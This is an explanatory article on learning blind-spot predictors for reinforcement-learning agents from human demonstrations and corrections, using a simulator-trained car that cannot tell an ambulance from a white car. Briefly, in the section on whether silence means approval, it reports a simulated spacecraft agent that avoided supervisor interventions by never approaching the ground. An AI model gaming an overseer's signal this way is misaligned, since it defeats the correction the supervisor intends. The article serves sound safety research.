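# Learning blind-spot models of reinforcement-learning agents from human demonstrations and corrections

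## What a blind spot is and how human feedback can expose it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Trial and error on a real road or with a real robot is slow and can hurt people, so developers often train the agent in a simulator before moving it to the real world. Every simulator leaves things out, and the agent can make mistakes where those omissions matter. A blind spot is a situation that looks ordinary to the agent but where, because of such an omission, its usual action is wrong. Blind-spot models are classifiers that predict which situations are blind spots. They learn from a person who either demonstrates the task or supervises the agent and steps in when it errs.

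In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) illustrated the problem with a self-driving car trained in a simulator that covers steering, turning and stopping but contains no emergency vehicles. The agent's representation of the world doesn't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so if an ambulance appeared on a real road, the agent would "confidently keep driving" when it should pull over and stop. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the simulator has no ambulances.

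Driverless cars do have trouble with emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a July 2026 statement from the US road-safety regulator, lists cases in which such cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flashing lights. The agency did not trace these failures to gaps in simulators, so the cases show that the example is realistic but not how often such gaps are the cause.

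### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the vehicles are, how fast they are moving, and whether a siren is on. An action is something the agent can do, such as driving on or pulling over. After each action, the world enters a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the immediate result was. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

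The next reward alone is a poor guide, since an action can pay off now and cause a crash ten seconds later. The agent therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually gives later rewards less weight. The Q-value of an action, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it, is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

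Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The size of a mistake is the difference between the Q-value of the best action and that of the action taken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that next to an ordinary white car, driving on has a Q-value of 10 and pulling over has a Q-value of 7, because an unnecessary stop wastes a little time. With an ambulance behind, pulling over still has a Q-value of 7, but driving on has a Q-value of −40. An agent then loses 3 by pulling over for the ordinary car and 47 by driving on in front of the ambulance.

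### The formal definition

The agent learns a policy π in a simulator, where it sees the whole state. In the real world, the state s has features that the simulator lacked, and the agent receives only an observation, o = obs(s), which keeps the features it knows and drops the rest. Many real states can therefore produce the same observation. Blind spots arise from these states because the policy takes o as its input and must choose the same action in all of them.

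A feature can be missing because the car has no sensor for it or because the designers left it off the list of inputs. It can also go missing in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network builds its own internal description of the world. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the extended version of the first paper, points out that nobody can specify in advance what that description will contain.

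The set-up also includes a teacher, called an "oracle" in the papers, who sees the real state. The teacher need not be human and could be another machine with different sensors. Lidar, for example, measures the three-dimensional shape that a camera misses, but not the colour that a camera records. The teacher has a real-world policy, assumed to be optimal in the basic version of the method, and an acceptability function A(s, a), which returns 0 if action a is acceptable in real state s and 1 if it is not.

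In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues counted an action as acceptable if its Q-value was less than a margin δ below that of the best action. The margin sets how strict the teacher is, from accepting only the best action to objecting only to serious errors. With δ = 5 and the invented numbers above, pulling over for an ordinary white car is acceptable, but driving on in front of an ambulance is not.

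The definition of a blind spot follows:

B(o) = 1 if ∃ s such that obs(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1; otherwise B(o) = 0.

An observation is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real state that produces that observation. The formula printed in both papers omits the condition obs(s) = o, but the sentence after it states the condition. Without it, an empty street would count as a blind spot for an agent that drives on there, because driving on is unacceptable in a different state, where an ambulance is present.

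Applied to the example, the definition gives this:

| Real state | Agent's observation | Agent's action | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large white car alongside | Large white vehicle | Drive on | 0 |
| Ambulance with its siren on | Large white vehicle | Drive on | 1 |
| Small red car alongside | Small red vehicle | Drive on | 0 |

The first two rows share an observation and one of them has a 1, so "large white vehicle" is a blind spot. "Small red vehicle" is safe as long as driving on is acceptable in every other real state with the same appearance.

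Whether an observation is a blind spot does not depend on how often each situation occurs. The observation is a blind spot whether the agent meets a thousand large white cars for every ambulance or only one. It does depend on the policy and the teacher. If the agent pulled over for every large white vehicle, the lenient teacher with δ = 5 would not object, and the observation would no longer be a blind spot. A strict teacher would object to each needless stop, so the observation would remain a blind spot whatever the agent did. This is the basic reason for predicting failures instead of simply changing the policy.

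### Why the agent's confidence gives no warning

It would be simpler if the agent could indicate when it is uncertain. Many machine-learning models give a confidence with each prediction. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this confidence should match the chance of being right, so that a user can tell when to disregard a prediction and the model can in effect answer "I do not know". Some robots already use such estimates, for instance to slow down where a collision seems harder to predict.

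This fails with look-alike states because the agent computes its confidence from the observation. The ambulance and the white car produce the same observation, so they produce the same confidence, whatever formula the designers choose. That confidence will also tend to be high, because driving on past large white vehicles went well in the simulator. With look-alike states, the familiar and new inputs overlap completely. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), a theoretical study of how to recognise inputs unlike the training data, states that perfect detection is impossible, in the most general setting, when familiar and new inputs overlap.

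If the camera does record the flashing lights but the trained network makes no use of them, the raw images differ, so a warning is possible in principle. Evidence from image classifiers suggests that it often won't come. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argued that training does not push a network to learn features that don't help with its task. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to pick out pictures of dogs by how far the network's internal features lay from those of the training images. The training task had not required telling dogs from cats, and the method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

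Confidence was also a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed as well. Training on more familiar images didn't solve the problem either. In one experiment, as the training data grew, uncertainty about the model's parameters shrank and the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

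These were classifiers of still images, not driving agents, and larger networks did slowly learn more of the distinguishing features. But the mechanism readily applies to driving, since an agent that never encountered an ambulance in training had no reason to learn what distinguishes one from other vehicles.

### Demonstrations and corrections

The missing information has to come from a teacher who sees the real state. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task, and at each step the agent compares the teacher's action with the one it would have taken. If a human driver pulls over for an ambulance where the agent would have driven on, the agent records an action mismatch. A mismatch only suggests a blind spot, because two different actions can both be acceptable.

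In a correction, the agent acts while the teacher supervises. Matheson's (2019) article about the MIT and Microsoft work, *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, describes a person in the driver's seat who takes the wheel only when the car behaves badly. By taking the wheel or leaving it alone, the person marks the car's action as unacceptable or acceptable.

Researchers more often use such feedback to teach an agent what to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for instance, treats a demonstration as an example of optimal behaviour, independent of anything the agent has done, and a correction as an improvement on a particular stretch of imperfect behaviour. A blind-spot method instead uses the feedback to record where the agent's own choices fail. Each entry is a label, 0 if the agent's action was or seemed acceptable and 1 if it was or seemed unacceptable.

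### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers use the labels to train a blind-spot predictor, a classifier that labels each observation as a blind spot or safe. It can flag a safe observation or miss a blind spot, so researchers need a score that reflects both errors.

Take 100 observations, of which 10 are blind spots. A predictor flags 12 of the 100, and 6 of those flags are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 6/12 = 0.5. Recall is the share of blind spots that the predictor flags, here 6/10 = 0.6. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

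F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.55

Plain accuracy would be misleading. This predictor classifies 90 of the 100 observations correctly (6 blind spots and 84 safe observations), but a predictor that never flags anything also gets 90 right while missing every blind spot.

F1 also has a weakness, since it gives precision and recall equal weight. Suppose the developers make the same predictor more cautious, so that it flags 30 observations and 9 of the flags are right. Recall rises to 0.9, precision drops to 0.3, and F1 falls to 0.45. The predictor may well be better on the road despite its lower F1, because it now misses one blind spot instead of four, though it also raises 15 more false alarms. Ramakrishnan and colleagues weighted precision and recall equally when they tested agents that could ask for help, and noted that a user who considers errors worse than questions could choose a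 different threshold.

### From feedback to a request for help

The agent takes its simulator policy into the real world, and the teacher gives feedback up to a fixed number of labels. Because look-alike states share an observation, the labels for one observation can contradict each other. For example, "large white vehicle" might receive many 0s from ordinary cars and a single 1 from the ambulance. An algorithm combines the labels for each observation into a single label, safe or blind spot, with a confidence level.

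The predictor then learns from these verdicts to estimate the probability that any observation is a blind spot, including observations no teacher labelled. Ramakrishnan and colleagues state that the method assumes blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe, rather than occurring at random. The agent has no feature for "ambulance", but it does observe size and colour, and ambulances tend to be large and white. If emergency vehicles came in every size and colour, the predictor could not use those features to tell risky observations from safe ones.

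While driving, the car compares the predictor's estimated probability with a threshold at every step. If the probability is above the threshold, the car asks the teacher what to do and takes that action. Otherwise, it follows its own policy. The predictor cannot distinguish the ambulance from ordinary large white cars any better than the policy can, so a car that asks for help at the ambulance will also ask at those cars, and most of the time the teacher's answer will be to drive on.

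## What demonstrations and corrections can and cannot show

One bad real state is enough to make an observation a blind spot, so a single confirmed error proves that it is one. If a teacher who sees the ambulance judges that driving on was wrong, "large white vehicle" is a blind spot, however well the agent does on other days. No number of approvals can rule out a blind spot, because even after a thousand 0s from ordinary white cars, the next white vehicle may be an ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this problem with look-alike states "state representation noise".

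### How many labels it takes to find a rare danger

Suppose that 2% of the real states that look like "large white vehicle" contain an ambulance, and that each label comes from an independent encounter. If p is the share of these states that are dangerous, all n labels come from safe states with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.02 and n = 50, this is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so an agent with 50 labels for this observation would have only approvals more than a third of the time.

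To have a 95% chance of at least one 1, the agent needs n labels such that 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, it needs 149 labels. As a rule of thumb, if each label has probability p of being 1, the agent needs about 3/p labels.

| Dangerous share of look-alike states | Chance that 50 labels all miss it | Labels for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
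| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

These counts are for one observation, and an agent may have thousands.

Approvals are still evidence that an observation is safe. Suppose that half of all observations of this kind are blind spots, where 2% of cases are dangerous, and the other half are safe. After 50 approvals, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a blind spot at (0.5 × 0.36) / (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5) ≈ 0.27, and after 149 approvals at about 0.05. Further approvals keep lowering the probability, but it never reaches zero.

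The independence assumption is optimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that samples within one run of a task depend on each other, so a longer run doesn't necessarily teach a learner more. For example, a car that follows the same white van for 50 steps collects 50 labels but has encountered only one vehicle. The 149 is therefore better read as the number of separate encounters.

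### When a disagreement is not a mistake

Look-alike states cause real blind spots to be labelled 0, but demonstrations can also cause safe observations to be labelled 1. Suppose a parked van partly blocks the road. The teacher moves out early, which has a Q-value of 10, and the agent would have moved out a little later, which has a Q-value of 9. Both actions are safe, but the agent records the mismatch as a 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this "action mismatch noise". An agent that treated every 1 as a blind spot would keep asking for help it didn't need.

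A match between the teacher's action and the agent's is more informative. If the teacher's action is acceptable and the agent would have done the same, the agent's action is acceptable in that real state.

False alarms are more common when the teacher is lenient. A teacher who demonstrates optimally takes the best action regardless of what they would tolerate from the agent, so strict and lenient teachers produce the same mismatches, but a lenient teacher considers fewer of them errors. Suppose a demonstration produces 100 mismatches, and in 80 of them the Q-value of the agent's action is less than 5 below that of the best action. A strict teacher would consider all 100 errors, while a lenient teacher with a margin of δ = 5 would consider only 20 errors, so the other 80 labels would be wrong.

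This weakens the asymmetry described at the start of the section, because with a plain demonstration, neither a single 1 nor a run of 0s proves anything.

### Which states the feedback reaches

The missed-danger calculation assumes that dangerous states appear in the feedback. If ambulances are 2% of the large white vehicles on the road but never appear while the teacher is giving feedback, more labels of the same kind won't help.

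A demonstration contains only the states that the teacher's driving leads to. A good driver who hears an ambulance's siren pulls over early and waits, so the recording shows the car at the kerb while the ambulance is still in the distance. The agent would have stayed in its lane until the ambulance was ten metres behind it, and that state is missing from the recording.

With corrections, the agent drives instead of the teacher. The agent stays in its lane as the ambulance approaches, and at perhaps 30 metres the teacher takes the wheel. This gives the agent a true label of 1 in a situation that its own behaviour led to. But because the teacher intervened, there are no labels for an ambulance at 20 metres or at 10. Those missing labels matter if the car later starts from such a position, for instance after turning out of a side street just ahead of an ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues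 ran into this problem in their game experiments, when an agent started close to a danger that the teacher had always steered it away from.

Leniency makes demonstrations noisier but corrections more informative. A strict teacher corrects every departure from the best action, which keeps the agent close to the path a demonstration would have taken, so the two kinds of feedback cover much the same states. A lenient teacher lets the agent stray until the stakes are high, so the labels come from states closer to danger.

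### Why errors can grow with the square of task length

The coverage problem predates blind-spot models and comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The learner's own actions determine which states it meets next, so the states it meets in use follow a different distribution from those in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the usual way of training such a learner ignores this difference.

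Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting bound. Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the states the expert visits. If J(π) is the learner's total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The T² factor arises because one mistake can lead to many more. Over T steps on the expert's path, the learner makes Tε mistakes on average. Any one of them can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to copy and may go wrong at every remaining step. Each mistake can therefore add up to T to the total cost, and T × Tε = T²ε. With a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average and the extra cost can reach 10. With 200 steps, it can reach 40.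 This is a worst case, but in some problems the cost does grow this way.

In their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the learner performs the task, the expert records what they would have done in each state it reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After enough rounds the extra cost is roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Drifting towards the edge of a lane is easy to correct, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the extra cost may again grow with the square of T.

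A blind-spot agent keeps its simulator policy and learns only where that policy fails, so it isn't an imitator and the formula doesn't give its error rate. The cause of the error still applies, because a predictor that learns from the states the teacher visits has to work in the states the agent visits. Corrections apply DAgger's remedy only in part. In DAgger's simplest form, the learner carries on after a mistake while the expert labels what it does, so the data include the states that follow mistakes. On a real road, that would mean letting the car block the ambulance. It is also a lot of work for the expert, and *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, calls labelling every state the learner visits impractical in many applications.

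More recently, Foster and colleagues proved that copying from demonstrations alone can avoid the quadratic growth if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more when it gives the expert's action less probability. If the expert follows one fixed rule throughout, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only linearly with task length. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, they found that the shortfall did not grow with task length once they had adjusted the reward for length.

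Their main guarantee requires that the learner be able to represent the expert's policy. A learner with a blind spot can't, because it has to treat the ambulance and the white car alike. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied such learners in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and named partial observability as one cause of the problem. They showed that the learned policy can be worse than the best one available to the learner by a factor that grows with task length. The same barrier applies to the step-by-step training objectives that interactive methods use, so collecting labels in the learner's own states doesn't fully remove it.

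*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the blind-spot setting. They call a problem "easy" when the learner can represent the expert, and "hard" when it can't and the expert also never visits some of the states the learner will reach. In the hard case, they argue, quadratic growth in error is inevitable without further interaction with the expert. In the intermediate "Goldilocks" case, the learner can't represent the expert, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so recorded demonstrations and an accurate simulator are enough to correct the mismatch. Blind spots look like the hard case, because careful teachers avoid dangerous states. Even if teachers did visit those states, the Goldilocks solution would need a simulator that includes whatever the agent is blind to, such as ambulances.

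### Five kinds of feedback compared

Label errors and gaps in coverage can occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one made a predictor inaccurate. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore compared five kinds of feedback. Besides corrections and plain demonstrations, they used reviewed demonstrations, after which the teacher says whether the agent's action would have been acceptable wherever it differed from the teacher's. They also used two controls in which a program draws real states at random. In one, the teacher judges the agent's action, and in the other, the agent only sees what the teacher would have done.

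| Feedback | Who or what picks the states | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The agent, until the teacher stops it | Whether the agent's own action was acceptable | States beyond the point where the teacher steps in |
| Demonstrations | The teacher | Where the agent would have acted differently | Whether a difference matters; states only the agent would reach |
| Reviewed demonstrations | The teacher | Which of those differences were errors | States only the agent would reach |
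| Random states, judged | Chance | Whether the agent's action was acceptable, anywhere in the world | Dangers that the draw happens to miss |
| Random states, compared | Chance | Where the two would act differently, anywhere in the world | Whether a difference matters; dangers that the draw happens to miss |

Look-alike states affect every row.

The controls are for comparison. Nobody would collect feedback at random states in practice, and putting a car into them would be unsafe. Reviewed demonstrations and judged random states both have reliable verdicts, so a difference in their results points to coverage as the cause. Plain and reviewed demonstrations cover the same states, so a difference in their results points to harmless mismatches.

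Reviewing a demonstration replaces doubtful labels with true ones, but it can make the agent less safe. An agent that treats every mismatch as a blind spot asks for help whenever it is about to leave the teacher's path. Some of these requests are false alarms, but they keep the agent in states where it has data. Once the teacher has cleared the harmless mismatches, the agent takes its own acceptable actions without asking. Several of these in a row can lead to a state that no demonstration covered, where the predictor has no basis for a warning. Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw this in their games with a lenient teacher.

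### Whether silence means approval

During corrections, a teacher gives feedback only when something is wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that "no feedback means that the agent's action is acceptable", so they label every uninterrupted step 0.

This is true for the simulated teacher because a program checks the Q-value of every action. For any other teacher, it holds only if the teacher is watching, notices the ambulance, reacts before the next step, and judges the action by where it leads rather than by how things look at the moment.

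Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) state in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that an action that draws no intervention may still lead to states where one is unavoidable. Suppose an ambulance is behind the car and the road is about to enter a narrow tunnel. The car drives past the last lay-by, which looks harmless, and the teacher says nothing. A minute later the car is blocking the ambulance in the tunnel, and the teacher objects, though by then no action would help. By the Q-value definition, the mistake was driving past the lay-by, and the agent's action in the tunnel is acceptable because nothing better is available. Labels based on when the teacher objected would therefore be wrong for both states.

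There is a good case for using silence all the same. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that a person who could have taken over and chose not to has told the robot that its behaviour was good enough, and that methods which learn only from the interruptions throw this away. They model the choice explicitly. If a_h is the action the person would take and a_r the one they expect from the robot, the probability that they step in is

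Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of intervening. People intervene more readily when a robot arm is heading for a glass jar than for a plastic one, because more is at stake, and less readily when intervening takes more effort.

Silence can also mislead under this model. The middle term depends on what the person *expects* the robot to do, because they have to decide before they see it act. In the ambulance example, the Q-values are 7 for pulling over and −40 for driving on. A person who is 99% sure that the car will pull over expects a value of 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × (−40) = 6.53, so stepping in gains only 0.47. With c set at 2, the formula gives a 6% chance that they step in. If they thought the odds were even, they would almost certainly take the wheel. Silence is therefore least reliable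 where the agent's failure would surprise people. This is likely to be true of blind spots, since a human driver would easily notice an ambulance and so expect the car to pull over.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their method on four simulated tasks, where it matched or beat every method they compared it with, including some that also learn from steps where no one intervened. These results show that the absence of an intervention can provide usable information. They are weaker evidence that people behave as the model assumes, because the simulated people in these tests followed the same model when deciding whether to intervene.

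How much a supervisor's silence reveals about a whole policy depends on how strict the supervisor is. Pronovost and colleagues give the example of a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stops it only if it descends too fast near the ground. The spacecraft can avoid being stopped by landing properly or by never going near the ground, and a method that learned only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground. If a supervisor objects to every action except the best, only the best policy avoids objections, but if they object only to one disastrous action in one state, many policies avoid them, most of them possibly useless. This is less of a problem for a blind-spot model, which doesn't try to learn the task from silence. Still, a session without corrections from a lenient teacher shows, at best, an absence of serious errors.

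If the teacher stays silent at half of all ambulances, an encounter with a large white vehicle produces a 1 only 1% of the time instead of 2%, and the agent needs 299 encounters instead of 149. Needless interruptions cause a different problem, because a 1 is then no longer proof. Real people may well interrupt needlessly by this standard. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people supervising a simulated robot tended to step in when its progress stalled, whether or not its latest action was poor.

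### Frequency and severity

Taken literally, the "at least one state" definition makes nearly every observation in a busy city a blind spot. A child could be hidden behind almost any parked van, so there is nearly always some real state behind the observation in which driving on would be wrong. A car that asked for help at every blind spot would ask almost constantly. The definition also does not account for how often each danger occurs.

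The acceptability function partly accounts for severity, because a lenient teacher ignores small losses. But it only records whether a loss is acceptable. With a threshold of δ = 5, a mistake with a loss of 6 and one with a loss of 47 both get a 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest letting the teacher give a rating on a continuous scale instead.

An agent can use a probability threshold to decide when to act, provided the probability measures the right thing. The predictor gives only the probability that a dangerous look-alike exists. Once a teacher has confirmed one ambulance, that probability is 1 for "large white vehicle", even if only one such vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance. Raising the threshold makes the agent act only on stronger evidence that a look-alike exists, but doesn't by itself make the agent account for how often one appears.

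For that, the agent needs the probability p that its *current* state is dangerous, given what it observes. If a mistake carries a penalty of L and a question a penalty of q, the agent should ask when p × L > q. The penalty for driving on in front of an ambulance is 47. If the penalty for a question is 0.5, the car should ask whenever p is above 0.5/47, or about 1.1%. It should ask if 2% of large white vehicles are ambulances and drive on if 0.1% are. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave this kind of comparison between the penalties for errors and questions to future work.

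The plain definition still has one advantage, which is that it holds across places. A dangerous look-alike exists both near a hospital and on a country road, but the share of ambulances is higher near the hospital, so a car that had learned p in one place could be badly wrong in the other. The share is also hard to estimate when it is small. Fifty encounters without an ambulance are still compatible with a share of almost 6%, at which asking would clearly be worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the share is below the 1.1% threshold, the car would need about 280 encounters in a row without one.

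## How labels become a blind-spot predictor

Once the teacher has finished labeling, the agent has a list of observations, each labeled with some 0s and 1s. Ramakrishnan and colleagues first group these labels by observation, then use other standard methods to turn them into a blind-spot predictor.

Grouping is easy if the agent has a limited set of observations, such as "large white vehicle" and "small red vehicle". It is harder with a camera, which almost never records exactly the same image twice, so almost every image would form its own group. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest clustering similar observations first. This can create new look-alikes, because an ambulance and a white van may end up in the same cluster even if the camera recorded a difference between them.

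### Why a majority vote fails

The simplest way to resolve contradictory labels is to use the most common one. Matheson gives the example of a car that acts acceptably nine times out of ten in situations it can't tell apart. A majority vote would label them all safe, even though the tenth involved an ambulance.

Majority voting is common in crowdsourcing, where many people label the same sentence or photograph. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, point out that it implicitly assumes the labellers are equally expert. With blind spots, majority voting can fail even when they are. When two people disagree about what a photograph shows, usually at least one of them is wrong, but nine 0s and a 1 from corrections can all be true, because they refer to different real states. If 30% of the labels from a blind spot are 1s, a majority of ten labels will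 be 1s only about 5% of the time, and collecting more labels makes the vote even less likely to find the blind spot.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use an algorithm that Dawid and Skene (1979) used in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate error rates in patient records without knowing the patients' true responses. We could count how often each class produces a 1 if we knew which observations were blind spots, but we need those rates to work out which observations are probably blind spots. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a rough guess and alternates between the two calculations.

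With two classes, the algorithm needs three numbers besides the labels:

- α, the base rate, which is the share of observations that are blind spots
- h, the chance that a label from a blind spot is a 1
- f, the chance that a label from a safe observation is a 1

The last two fill a small error table (a "confusion matrix" in the papers), with one row for blind spots and one for safe observations. For each observation, let n₀ and n₁ be its numbers of 0s and 1s, and let b be the estimated probability that it is a blind spot. The algorithm starts by setting b to the share of 1s, n₁ / (n₀ + n₁). It then updates the three numbers, summing over all labelled observations:

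α = average of b

h = Σ b·n₁ / Σ b·(n₀ + n₁)

f = Σ (1 − b)·n₁ / Σ (1 − b)·(n₀ + n₁)

This is the maximization step. An observation that is probably a blind spot counts mostly towards h, and one that is probably safe counts mostly towards f. In the expectation step, the algorithm uses the new numbers to update b for every observation by Bayes' rule:

B = α × h^n₁ × (1 − h)^n₀

S = (1 − α) × f^n₁ × (1 − f)^n₀

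b = B / (B + S)

B and S measure how well "blind spot" and "safe" explain the observation's labels. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose this method because it has few parameters, works with sparse labels and has done well across many problems. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) proved how quickly a modified version converges, though for many workers labelling many items rather than for one teacher. Paun and colleagues explain that the original method gives each labeller a separate error table. The blind-spot version uses a single table for all labels, and the main difference between one label and the next is which real state the agent met.

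### Corrections fix half of the table

If an observation is safe, the agent's action is acceptable in every real state that looks that way to the agent, so a reliable teacher never objects to it. For corrections, Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore set the safe row of the error table to 100% 0s and 0% 1s, so f = 0. The same holds for reviewed demonstrations and judged random states, because in both the teacher judges the agent's own action.

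With f = 0, a single 1 makes S zero and b equal to 1. If all the labels are 0s, the formula becomes

b = α(1 − h)^n₀ / [α(1 − h)^n₀ + 1 − α]

If the base rate is 0.2 and a label from a blind spot has a 0.3 chance of being a 1, then after two 0s, b = 0.2 × 0.49 / (0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11. After ten 0s, b is about 0.007. The table compares these results with those from a majority vote and from demonstrations, assuming that a safe observation produces a harmless mismatch in 10% of demonstrations.

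| Labels for one observation | Majority vote | b from corrections (f = 0) | b from demonstrations (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 0s | Safe | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Ten 0s | Safe | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Nine 0s, one 1 | Safe | 1 | 0.07 |
| Seven 0s, three 1s | Safe | 1 | 0.54 |

An observation with nine 0s and one 1 is certainly a blind spot if the labels come from corrections, but probably safe if they come from demonstrations. Under these assumptions, ten correction labels per observation would expose about 97% of blind spots, because the chance that all ten labels for a blind spot are 0s is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03.

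This certainty is justified only if the teacher never objects needlessly. If the teacher interrupted 1% of the time at safe observations, the correct probability for nine 0s and a 1 would be about 0.25. The constrained algorithm would still give a probability of 1, because it cannot attribute any label of 1 to a teacher's mistake. Such errors make the agent ask too often, which is usually safer than missing a blind spot but wastes the teacher's time.

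### How the algorithm finds the base rate

In practice, nobody gives the algorithm the values 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose corrections give two labels to each of the agent's 1,000 observations. Of these, 18 have two 1s, 84 have one 1 and 898 have none, so 6% of all labels are 1s. That percentage fits a base rate of 0.2 with h = 0.3 and a base rate of 0.6 with h = 0.1 equally well, since both products are 0.06.

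The repeated labels settle the matter. With a base rate of 0.6 and h = 0.1, about 6 observations would have two 1s, not 18. If every observation had only one label, nothing in the data could distinguish the two explanations. EM works through the example as follows:

| Round | Base rate α | h | b for an observation with two 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
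| 3 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Final values | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The first guess is too low because it counts every observation without a 1 as safe. Each round of EM then assigns a little more blind-spot probability to those 898 observations. The estimates take around 50 rounds to get close to their final values, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of EM as a "slow but sure way" to obtain them.

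In the final estimate, about 200 of the 1,000 observations are blind spots. Only 102 of these have a label of 1, and the other 98 or so are among the 898 observations with two 0s. The algorithm can estimate how many blind spots it has missed but can't identify them.

This estimate assumes that all blind spots share the same h. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, criticise the Dawid-Skene model on related grounds. They write that it adjusts for differences between raters but misses other patterns in the ratings, and they add effects for each item, such as its difficulty. For an agent, the items differ in how often a dangerous look-alike appears. Suppose that ambulances are 2% of large white vehicles, while 30% of the labels for an average blind spot are 1s. After ten 0s, the algorithm would put the probability of a blind spot at 0.7%. Using the correct 2%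 with the same base rate would give 17%. The shared rate therefore makes the algorithm most overconfident about the rarest dangers, which the teacher's labels are also most likely to miss.

### Demonstrations allow no such constraint

Because harmless mismatches in plain demonstrations give some safe observations 1s, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the algorithm estimate both rows of the error table.

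Two labels per observation are enough to estimate α and h from corrections, as in the example above. For demonstrations, the algorithm must also estimate f, but two labels per observation provide only two independent numbers, because the shares of observations with zero, one or two 1s add up to 100%. Even if every assumption of the model holds, at least some observations need three or more labels before the data can determine α, h and f.

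The formulas also don't determine which of the two groups is the dangerous one. The labels would fit equally well if α became 1 − α and h and f were swapped. The starting guess breaks the tie by giving observations with more 1s a higher b. The algorithm then separates observations with many mismatches from observations with few. These groups correspond to blind spots and safe observations only if blind spots produce clearly more mismatches. With a lenient teacher, harmless mismatches can hide the difference.

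A few verified examples would help. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine labels from two language models, starting the algorithm from 400 human annotations treated as correct. It also assumed in its prior that each language model was more often right than wrong. The blind-spot method has no such verified set for plain demonstrations. Reviewing a small share of the mismatches could provide verified 1s, but not verified 0s, because no number of approvals proves an observation safe.

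### Training the random forest

So far the agent has estimates only for observations that appeared in the feedback. To cover the rest, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Each tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests to the observation, such as whether the vehicle is longer than five metres or whether it is white. The trees differ because they are built with some randomness, and the forest combines their predictions into a probability.

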